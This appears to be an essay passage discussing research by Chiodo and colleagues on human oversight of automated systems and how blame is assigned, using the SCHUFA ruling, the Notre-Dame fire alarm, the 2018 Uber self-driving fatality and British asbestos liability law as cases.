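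Human oversight can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency's automated scoring is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In their reading, the lender's employee seemed to have the final say but did nothing that a program couldn't have done.

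Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five groups: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They apply this scheme to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, where the alarm system was automatic but not AI. It sent the word "fire" without an exact location to an employee on his third day in the job. Checking the alarm required a six-minute climb to the attic, and the guard went to the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The procedure depended on two people with little training and very little information, so "human error" would be a poor summary of what went wrong.

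The most important case for responsibility is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognize a jaywalker. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left but warned the employee with only 0.2 seconds left, about the time a person needs to react. The employee had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

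The operator faced all the criminal liability and Uber none. The operator bore some blame, since someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But other people had chosen how the software classified pedestrians, when it would warn the operator, and how to supervise a job in which attention easily lapses. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the operator's position, who protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

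The roles behind and above the loop do help in this case, because asking who filled them would have identified the engineers and managers as well as the person in the loop. There was no responsibility gap in the strict sense, since several people had relevant knowledge and control, but only the person in the loop was held criminally liable.

It helps less where people and AI work closely together. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety, because the person has more chances to notice and correct a problem. But they argue that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. Each human answer changes what the AI does next, and each question from the AI changes how the person sees the task, so it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a failure. They call this trade-off between safety and clear responsibility unavoidable.

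That claim is probably too strong. A log can show which of countless possible directions a session took and who did what. It can't show how things would have gone if the person had answered one question differently, because their later answers would have changed too. So an investigator can often establish who took part, but not how much each person's contribution mattered.

For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos law. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable for a share of the damages proportional to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which let mesothelioma victims claim the full amount from any one responsible employer.

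Either rule would apply to people behind and above the loop as well as the person in it. But proportional shares would be much harder to set for AI. Courts could measure exposure to asbestos in years, but there is no common unit for the risk added by an engineer who chooses poor training data, a manager who sets a tight deadline, and an operator who looks away.
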